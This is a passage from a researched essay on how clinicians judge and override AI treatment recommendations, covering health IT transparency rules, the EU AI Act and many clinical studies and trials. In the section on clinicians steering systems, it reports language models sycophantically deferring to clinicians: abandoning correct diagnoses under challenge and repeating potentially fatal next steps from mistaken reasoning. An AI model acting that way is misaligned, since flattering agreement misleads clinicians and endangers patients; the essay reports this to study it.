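A separate American rule required developers to describe some AI tools whether or not they were medical devices, but the government has repealed it. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which sets standards for certified electronic record software. More than 96% of American hospitals use such software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool had to give users 31 pieces of information about it, called source attributes. The rule defined predictive tools broadly enough to cover treatment recommendations based on a trained model.

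The attributes include who developed and paid for the tool, what it is for, what data its developers trained it on, how they tested it and what its known risks are. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users must be able to read them in plain language, on the screen or through a link. People often compare these descriptions to nutrition labels. A label listing Watson's training data might have revealed that the patients in it were made up, and one for Epic's model would have had to include how Epic tested it.

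In October 2026 ONC published a final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that removes the label requirement. The rule also stops requiring developers to manage the risks of these tools as a condition of certification, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). The labels remain required until the repeal takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

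ONC's main reason for the repeal was that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients. It also said the cost of complying discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. When it first proposed the repeal, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

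Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments opposed removing the labels. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not clinicians at the bedside. This is a good argument, because doctors seldom read the leaflet in a box of tablets, but pharmacists and the people who write hospital guidelines use the same information. Neither side seems to have strong evidence about how often hospitals used the labels or whether they made patients safer.

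Dr Parker would lose less than her hospital would. A label describes the tool in general, so she might learn from it that the developers had tested PE-TER on few patients with kidney disease, but not what data the tool had used tonight. The requirement also never covered a chatbot that a doctor opens in a web browser.

Hospitals can still demand the same information when they buy software. Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 attributes a condition of the contract, asking for them again whenever the developer updates the model, and recording which alerts staff override. A large hospital has the bargaining power and staff to do this, but a small one may not. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, found that 61% of hospitals using such models had checked their accuracy on the hospital's own data. Clinicians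 at the other 39% could not find out from their hospital how well a model worked on patients like theirs.

Records of overrides can show how often clinicians disagree with an AI. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is running a pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. This means that clinicians approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. The public learned this only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. These decisions were about payment, not which treatment is best, but a hospital's own records of disagreements could be just as informative.

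### Article 13 of the EU AI Act

European law will require more, if it applies. Under Article 13 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the person or organisation using the system in its work, here usually the hospital.

The system must come with clear instructions for use. These must cover its purpose, its accuracy and how the developer measured that accuracy, when the system could be dangerous, and how people should oversee it. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well it performs for specific groups of patients and what data the developer used to train and test it. They must describe any features that help explain its output, but Article 13 doesn't clearly require the developer to explain each recommendation.

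The information about patient groups could be the most useful to Dr Parker. If PE-TER does worse for patients who have bled before, she should be able to find that out in advance. But the words "where appropriate" leave the developer some room to decide which groups to report. The instructions will go to the hospital, so she will benefit only if someone there passes on the important parts before she needs them. A two-line warning beside PE-TER's recommendation would help her more than a 60-page manual on the hospital's intranet.

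Like Article 14, Article 13 won't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and under the proposed changes to EU device law it might never apply to them by default. Until then, Europe's device rules require instructions that describe a product's purpose, performance and risks. As in the United States, they don't entitle a clinician to know why the software made a particular recommendation. If Dr Parker worked in Munich, she could read PE-TER's manual, but she would still depend on its developer having chosen to show whether it had taken the earlier bleed into account.

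## Whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad

Even if Dr Parker knew everything PE-TER's developer knows, she would still have to decide whether tonight's recommendation was good. Researchers have tested how well clinicians do this by showing them advice that is sometimes wrong and recording how they respond. Their performance has ranged from fairly good to barely better than chance.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

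Many studies of treatment systems have measured how many recommendations clinicians accept. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers depend too much on such measures. A high acceptance rate may only mean that clinicians would have chosen the same treatment anyway, so *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts acceptance only where the person's first decision differed from the AI's.

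The overall rate at which clinicians follow advice doesn't show which recommendations they followed. That takes two rates. The first is how often clinicians adopt the advice when it is right and they were wrong. The second is how often they keep their own answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. Someone who follows 70% of advice at random will score about 70% on the first and 30% on the second. The two rates add up to about 100% for anyone who follows advice at random, and to 200% for someone who always makes the right choice.

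*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates. In the study, 46 dermatology physicians each answered 16 questions, many about diagnosis or treatment. They first answered alone. After seeing an answer with citations from CORA, a language-model assistant, they could change their answers.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Number of cases | Physician's final answer was right |
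|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 (64.3%) |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 (64.6%) |

The two rates add up to 129%, so the physicians could partly tell good advice from bad. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the study's figures imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have been more accurate if they had copied all its answers.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) wouldn't count copying an accurate system as appropriate reliance, only as compliance. That is a fair use of the term, though a patient might still prefer a doctor who complies with an accurate system. The ability to tell good advice from bad matters most when the system is no better than the clinician, or when nobody knows how good it is.

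The physicians in this study relied heavily on the citations. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and their decisions followed those ratings closely:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician adopted its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept own right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

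Using citations this way was partly reasonable, because CORA was right in 84% of these disagreements when a source seemed to support it and 67% when none did. But when CORA's wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases. The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves rated whether the sources supported CORA. A physician whom CORA had already convinced may have read its sources more generously.

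### How physicians adapted poor sepsis advice

A treatment recommendation can be partly right, unlike an answer to a multiple-choice question. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied what intensive care physicians do with such advice. Their AI system finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' records and groups them by treatment. It then recommends a treatment for the next four hours, choosing the one with the lowest death rate from twelve combinations of fluid management and vasopressors.

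The first evaluation scored the system on the records of 6,928 patients that were not used in training. The method gives more weight to periods when doctors did what the system would have recommended. The score combines survival with changes in how ill the patient was, and a positive difference in score favours the system over the original clinicians.

| Patients | Difference in score | 95% confidence interval |
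|---|---|---|
| All | 2.97 | 1.22 to 4.61 |
| Most severely ill | 2.37 | −1.28 to 5.37 |
| Very different treatments all plausible | −1.43 | −4.21 to 1.83 |
| Many treatments plausible | −1.70 | −4.97 to 3.72 |
| Abnormal results in many organ systems | −2.98 | −6.24 to 1.38 |

The system beat the original clinicians overall. It may have done worse than them in the last three groups, but those intervals all include zero, so the data don't show that it did. Its advantage was significantly smaller for patients with many abnormal results, and for those whose plausible treatments were very different, than for everyone else. Physicians are likely to want help with these patients in particular.

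The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases based on real patients. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, and decided one case without any.

| What the physician saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
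|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The recommended treatment was usually not optimal in these cases, but physicians who saw it made optimal choices far more often than they would have by always following it. They also did better than physicians working unaided, although that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the advice may not have helped.

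These physicians chose exactly what the system recommended in 26.8% of decisions, while unaided physicians chose the same treatment in 8.0%. The increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. The quality of the advice did affect how often physicians with the system's advice chose a neighbouring treatment, one that differed from the recommendation by a single step in either fluids or vasopressors. For example, if the system recommended more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, a neighbouring treatment would be the same amount of fluid with one vasopressor.

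When the advice was good, physicians chose neighbouring plans less often than they would have unaided (21.3% versus 48.7%). When it was poor, they seemed to choose them more often (38.8% versus 25.5%), though that increase could be due to chance. Physicians tended to accept the fluid part of a recommendation and adjust the vasopressors. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think an unexpected recommendation made physicians reassess the patient. Seven physicians described something similar in their comments, including one who said the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

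This is the closest experimental evidence on compromises like the short course of anticoagulation that Dr Parker might choose, and it only partly supports them. When the advice in these six cases was poor, a plan one step away from it was often good, and was far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. But if the patient should have no anticoagulant at all, both PE-TER's full dose and a short course would be wrong.

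The experiment also shows how a hospital could misread its own records. Nearly three quarters of the decisions made with a single recommendation would count as overrides, including those in which the physician accepted half of the recommendation.

The less prescriptive formats did not protect physicians from bad advice, though the researchers had expected them to because these formats left more of the reasoning to the physician. Physicians shown a list of treatments to avoid became less likely to choose a listed treatment even when it was a good one. Some of those shown several options found them confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A system that offers one recommendation for each of a patient's possible goals would need to make clear why its recommendations differ.

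The results may not apply to simpler cases, and most of the physicians worked at academic hospitals. The experts' ratings are only a substitute for knowing whether patients would have survived.

### Health workers in Nigeria

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker judgement at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers, who train for three years, saw 660 patients and drafted a care plan for each, then revised it after reading feedback from a language model. A physician saw each patient separately and provided the actual care.

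The model made about 3.8 recommendations per patient. The researchers treated a recommendation as helpful if it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, and used GPT-5 to do the sorting. By this standard 53% were helpful, 35% were unhelpful and the rest were unclear. The health workers followed 34% of them. The study's counts give these rates for each type:

| Type of recommendation | Helpful ones followed | Unhelpful ones followed |
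|---|---|---|
| All | 37% | 34% |
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |

Across all recommendations, the health workers were barely better than chance at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. Their rates of following helpful advice and rejecting unhelpful advice add up to about 104%, compared with 129% for the dermatology physicians; chance would give 100%. The health workers' total is low partly because they ignored most suggestions about recording symptoms and examinations, many of which were helpful. Their total for prescriptions, which matters more here, was higher, at about 117%.

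The physician's plan is an imperfect standard for judging suggestions, because a good suggestion looks unhelpful if the physician didn't think of it. Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients preferred the plans revised with the model's help, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement.

The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they reported a model error in only 0.5%. They had to document any error they reported, which may have discouraged reporting. Even so, a hospital that asked its staff whether an AI system was useful would learn little about whether they were following the right recommendations.

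### The dispute over deliberate errors

Some researchers plant errors in the advice so that they know exactly which recommendations are wrong. Qazi and colleagues did this in a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The trial prompted Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's framework. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions if they wished. Half the physicians got error-free suggestions. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases.

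Physicians offered error-free ChatGPT suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only those who consulted it, their scores were lowered by about 20 points.

The paper attributes this drop to automation bias, but the trial's design can't establish that. No group worked without AI, and the comparison group received good advice on every case. A physician who spotted and ignored all three erroneous recommendations would still have lacked the good advice that the comparison group received on those cases, and would probably have scored lower.

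A rough calculation suggests that the errors misled some physicians. If those given flawed suggestions did as well as the comparison group on the three unaltered cases, they averaged about 62% on the other three. American physicians working without AI averaged 75% on written cases in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues. The physicians in the two trials had different backgrounds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

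A physician who was misled may not have shown automation bias, because someone who didn't know enough to recognise an error had no information that contradicted it. Following a source that is usually right can also be sensible, and nobody had told these physicians that half the suggestions might be wrong. But the error affects the patient the same way whether or not it counts as automation bias, and twenty hours of training were not enough to prevent it.

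Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians suggestions from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

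This is encouraging because a hospital could add such a warning without retraining anyone. But other models may catch a planted error more easily than one they would all make, and a green light on such an error could make false confirmation worse.

### Who should go first

Several writers want clinicians to decide before they see the AI's advice, so that the advice doesn't influence their first judgement. Everett and colleagues tested this in a trial of 70 American physicians, who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first. The other group wrote their own answers and then gave them to the AI, which responded with its analysis and a comparison of the two.

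Physicians averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 8.9 points higher when the AI went first on the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts that would most affect care. When the AI went second, its advice improved these parts in 52 cases and worsened them in 12.

This doesn't show that seeing the AI first makes physicians better judges of its advice. The AI alone scored about 87%, so physicians would tend to score higher if they followed it more, for whatever reason. Following it more would lower their scores when the AI is worse than they are, as it was in the complex sepsis cases.

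The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, and 48% of the time when it had already seen the physician's answers, even though it had been instructed to disregard them.

### When the clinician steers the system

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this influence on 21 versions of eight language models, using 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models saw either an expert's reasoning or that of an imaginary clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis.

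After seeing the expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. This partly reflects copying, since the expert's list contained the answer. After seeing the mistaken clinician's reasoning, they included it less often, by 5.4 points on average and 29.8 points for GPT-4o, the worst affected. Of the suggested next steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one run, and one version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11%.

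This weakens the evidence that agreement provides. Suppose a clinician and a system are each right 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent. If the system sometimes just repeats the clinician's answer, the results change as follows:

| How often the system repeats the clinician | Chance that they are right when they agree | Clinician's errors that the system flags |
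|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 80% |
| Half the time | 86% | 40% |
| Always | 80% | None |

In the last row, the system's agreement adds nothing, but the clinician may feel more confident because of it.

Many clinicians probably ask for confirmation in this way. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases with language models. When the clinicians could use a chatbot as they liked, they mostly looked things up or sought confirmation. They scanned the answer for one detail that supported their view and moved on. They engaged more critically when the researchers changed the set-up, for example by showing the AI's reasoning as a diagram or having it act as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note.

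A clinician can avoid steering the system by writing down a plan and showing it only after the system has given its own, so the two judgements start out independent. If the clinician has to share a plan, admitting doubt helps. In three models that Lopez and colleagues tested, stating that the clinician was not confident recovered most of the accuracy lost to mistaken reasoning. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the recommendations that appeared in more than half the runs also removed most of the dangerous suggestions, while retaining about 73% of the expert's helpful ones.

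Arguing with a chatbot can also mislead a clinician. The researchers challenged each model's diagnosis, sometimes with the correct one and sometimes with a plausible wrong one. GPT-4o backed down in 100% of cases when it had been wrong and in 97% when it had been right, so backing down was almost no evidence that its first diagnosis was wrong. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned at length backed down in about 27% of cases when wrong and 6% when right. When one of these versions backed down, the clinician had better reason to think the challenge was correct, but these versions also resisted most valid corrections.

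Newer models have replaced all of these, so a hospital would need to test the one it uses. Dr Parker could run a simple test herself by describing her patient to a chatbot in two separate conversations, once saying that she favours monitoring and once saying that she favours heparin. If it agrees with her both times, she should give its agreement very little weight.

### Whether expertise helps

Evidence is mixed on whether experienced clinicians are better at recognising bad advice. Everett and colleagues found that years of experience made no significant difference to physicians' scores. The intensive care specialists in the sepsis experiment handled poor advice better than the Nigerian health workers, but the two groups also differed in their patients, software and how the researchers judged success.

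Expertise can change how often a clinician should override the AI, even if it doesn't make bad advice easier to spot. In the melanoma study, the best physicians were usually right when they disagreed with the AI, so an excellent physician who often rejects its advice may have good reason to.

Clinicians might also learn which recommendations to distrust by seeing the results. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether they do. In the first experiment, 105 physicians decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 imaginary patients. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient had recovered.

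The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, the physicians did not notice that the drug had no effect.

The physicians' choices made the mistake hard to discover. On average, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fare without the drug. They left about 13 of the other patients untreated, and their rating for that group was almost exactly right. The labels also did harm, because treating those 13 would have produced six or seven more recoveries on average.

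The same researchers had earlier found this pattern among ordinary internet users, so being a doctor didn't prevent it. But the disease was fictional and the physicians knew nothing about the patients except their labels, which left them little chance to use their medical knowledge. In a hospital, they might have noticed that the labels made no clinical sense.

The experiment still shows why clinicians may not discover a system's errors by using it. If Dr Parker's colleagues nearly always give the full dose when PE-TER recommends it, they will rarely see how such patients do with monitoring instead.

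### Losing the skill to disagree

Clinicians who rely on a system for years may lose the ability to judge its advice. In a survey of American health workers that Scientific American reported in July 2026, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews their results, which cover only colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the system arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after.

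Missing adenomas in an extra 6 of every 100 patients would be a serious loss. But the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, and the patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, so they may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026) calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial in which AI neither improved nor reduced doctors' unaided skill.

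This loss may not matter much while the system is on and working well. The American College of Gastroenterology (2025) points out that earlier studies suggest doctors find more adenomas with AI than without it. The loss matters more when the system fails, because the doctor then has to notice the failure and work without AI.

Spotting a growth on a screen is also different from choosing a treatment. The Polish study is the only one *Augmentation or erosion?* found with direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to AI, so it is still unclear whether treatment recommenders have the same effect. The risk may be greater for doctors who never learned to work without them. Some of Dr Parker's junior colleagues may never have treated a pulmonary embolism without seeing PE-TER's recommendation first.

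Recording a plan before seeing the recommendation would also give junior doctors regular practice at forming their own view. The hospital could compare their plans from year to year, which would give it some warning if their judgement was getting worse.

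## What happens to patients when advice is followed or overridden

A clinician who can't tell whether a recommendation is good can still consider which mistake would hurt the patient more. Suppose there are two options and exactly one is right. Let *p* be the chance that the system's advice is right, *F* the harm from following it when it is wrong, and *V* the harm from overriding it when it is right. Weighing each harm by its probability, as in the earlier example of a cancer scan, shows that following is better when

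*p* > *F*/(*F* + *V*)

In an earlier example, a system that was more accurate than the clinician was right in 69% of their disagreements. The best response to its advice depends on the costs, as these totals for 100 such disagreements show:

| *F* | *V* | Follow if *p* is above | Total harm from always following | Total harm from always overriding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 31 | 69 |
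| 3 | 1 | 75% | 93 | 69 |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 31 | 207 |

In the second row, the clinician should override the advice even though it is probably right. In the third row, the clinician should follow the advice, even if its chance of being right were only 30%.

How sure a clinician needs to be before following a system's advice can differ for each treatment it recommends. Thrombolysis can cause bleeding in the brain, so a clinician should be fairly sure before following advice to give it. One dose of a safe antibiotic for suspected sepsis requires much less certainty, because waiting could be fatal.

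PE-TER is about as accurate as Dr Parker's colleagues, so its chance of being right when they disagree is roughly 50%. She should therefore give the full dose if wrongly leaving the clot untreated would be worse than wrongly giving the drug, and monitor if wrongly giving the drug would be worse. That comparison should include the patient's view of clots and bleeds. Dr Parker also needs to know how often each mistake injures someone, which researchers have measured far less often than accuracy.

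### A trial in Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by the company Penda Health. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask.

In a randomised trial, 52 of 103 clinical officers received AI Consult, a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor issue and red for a critical one. Officers could ignore the signals.

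The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and staff phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. A treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. The main analysis covered 9,347 patients:

| | With AI Consult | Without it |
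|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admissions or deaths | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the AI, but the interval includes 1, so the tool may have made no difference.

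The adjusted ratio favours the AI even though slightly more of its patients had a treatment failure, probably because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, treated 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% of the others. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, the raw percentages would make the AI look worse than it was. The estimates for individual clinics favoured the AI at 14 of the 16. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted ratio, and the actual number of failures was higher with the AI.

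Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. They designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the treatment plans as more appropriate when officers had the AI. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, a co-author, gives one reason why better plans might not lead to better results. Many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning changes few outcomes.

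Officers in the trial's control group never saw the advice, so their patients were treated much as they would be in a clinic where everybody ignored it. The trial's range implies at most about 13 more failures per 1,000 patients in such a clinic than in one that used the tool as the trial's other officers did. The difference might be larger if officers with the tool followed more of its good advice.

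### What the officers did with red alerts

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Officers wholly rejected 23% of the alerts. The reviewers considered only 28% of the officers' decisions justified, which sounds like a severe verdict on overriding. But that figure covers every decision, including those to follow the advice. The counts in the paper's flow diagram separate them:

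| | Followed | Partly followed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate advice | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral advice | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate advice | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| **All advice** | 195 | 573 | 232 |
| **Decisions judged justified** | 180 (92%) | 86 (15%) | 18 (8%) |

The reviewers approved of nearly all the decisions to follow the advice fully and very few of the other decisions. The advice was good in 206 of the 232 cases where it was rejected.

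Officers rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, but they fully followed about the same share of each (21% and 20%). These comparisons are rough because only 42 alerts were unsafe. The health workers in the Nigerian study showed similarly weak judgement.

An unjustified decision doesn't necessarily harm the patient. Agweyu and colleagues compare patients by whether the officer had the tool, not by whether the officer followed it, so their results don't show how the patients in those 206 cases fared. The reviewers also hadn't met the patients, so an officer who rejected an alert because of something obvious in the room but missing from the notes could look careless to them.

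### The earlier study at the same clinics

Penda had already tested AI Consult between January and April 2025. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Independent physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits and found 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The study's figures imply that about 50% of visits in the AI group had a treatment error, compared with about 57% in the group without the tool.

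About eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff reached fewer than 40% of patients. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped to analyse it. Physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. Even so, both studies found better treatment on paper but no clear improvement in patients' outcomes.

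The earlier study is more informative about the effect of ignoring alerts. In the first month, visits ended with an unresolved red alert about as often in the AI group as in the control group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. The AI group made 4% fewer treatment errors, which is consistent with no effect. Penda then coached the officers and told them how they ranked against their colleagues in acting on alerts. Unresolved alerts in the AI group fell to about 20% of visits, and the reduction in errors grew to 13%.

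Officers had probably been missing some of the tool's benefit by ignoring good alerts. But Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its instructions during the first month, so the coaching may not explain all of the improvement. Ranking staff by how many alerts they resolve could backfire with a less accurate system, because it would also reward them for following bad advice.

Twelve reports of possible harm came in during the study. Two patients died:

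- A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw an officer in the control group. The software had recorded several red alerts recommending a closer check of the heart and lungs, but the officer couldn't see them.
- A baby with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen saw an officer in the AI group. Several red alerts recommended giving oxygen and checking the baby's breathing again. Red alerts weren't displaying reliably at that stage, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them.

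Korom and colleagues judged that both deaths might have been prevented if the officers had seen and followed the advice, but it is not proven in either case that a clinician read good advice and rejected it. The researchers found no report in which the advice itself had caused harm, though in three reports the tool failed to suggest something safer. One of those three patients received a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

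Following an alert can also visibly help a patient. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert suggested checking the baby's heart because it was beating fast. Njeri heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She said the child "would have just gone home" without the alert.

### Overridden drug alerts

Researchers have studied overrides of pop-up drug warnings for more than 20 years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of alerts. Reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study. Overrides of allergy warnings were usually appropriate, often because the patient had taken the drug before without trouble. For kidney warnings, the share of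 overrides judged appropriate ranged from 27% to 88%.

Only five of the 23 studies looked for injuries from the drugs. All five found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

The clearest figures come from six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Pharmacists there judged 82% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. When the patient then received the drug, a possible or definite injury followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 of every 100 appropriate ones. Most were only possible injuries, because patients in intensive care can become confused or develop an abnormal heart rhythm for many reasons. One patient with an abnormal heart tracing had a cardiac arrest after a doctor overrode a warning about a new drug, and died a few days later. Reviewers thought the drug might have contributed.

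Other studies are less alarming. Wong, Amato and Seger (2017), in *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in the intensive care unit*, examined records of more than 47,000 overridden alerts and identified seven injuries, which were again more likely after mistaken overrides. In primary care, *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that 338 of 496 overrides (68%) were appropriate. Many of the remaining overrides exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure, though this does not mean the patients were injured. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode the most alerts, so it may not represent their colleagues.

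These studies suggest that clinicians override most drug alerts because most of the alerts don't matter. The danger is that clinicians get used to dismissing alerts. Robert Wachter's *The Digital Doctor* (2015) describes a case at a children's hospital in San Francisco. A doctor meant to order one tablet of an antibiotic for a 16-year-old, but the software treated the number entered as a dose per kilogram of body weight, so the order became 38½ tablets. The doctor and a pharmacist each dismissed an overdose warning. The nurse thought the dose was strange, but she gave it because the barcode system confirmed that it matched the order. The boy had a seizure but survived.

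The doctor and the pharmacist overrode a correct warning, and the nurse treating the same patient then wrongly accepted a computer's reassurance despite her doubts.

### Harm from following bad advice

The best-documented injuries from wrong output involve software that reads heart tracings. In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun and colleagues (2004) found 382 patients whom a computer had wrongly labelled as having atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Doctors failed to correct the mistake for 92 of them, and as a result 39 patients received unnecessary treatment, including anticoagulants, the same kind of drug that PE-TER recommends. The software gave only a diagnosis, but that diagnosis led directly to the prescription.

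Bad advice can also be deliberate. In 2020 the medical records company Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle a case over payments from an opioid manufacturer. According to the US Department of Justice, the company had let the manufacturer help design alerts about pain treatment, and doctors who saw the alerts prescribed long-acting opioids more often than those who didn't. Nobody has established how many patients became addicted or died as a result.

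Making sound advice hard to override can also put patients at risk. A trial at two Philadelphia hospitals tested a warning against giving the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect. Clinicians who saw a version that was almost impossible to override followed it 57% of the time, compared with 13.5% for those who saw ordinary warnings. The hospitals stopped the trial after six months because four patients had to wait for a drug they needed, although none of them was harmed, according to Penn Medicine.

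The stronger alert appeared 194 times, so it changed roughly 85 more prescriptions than the ordinary warning would have. Whether it was right to stop the alert depends on how many serious bleeds those changes would have prevented. In the formula's terms, the hospitals could see *F* in four patients' records but could only estimate *V*.

### Trials that measured patients' outcomes

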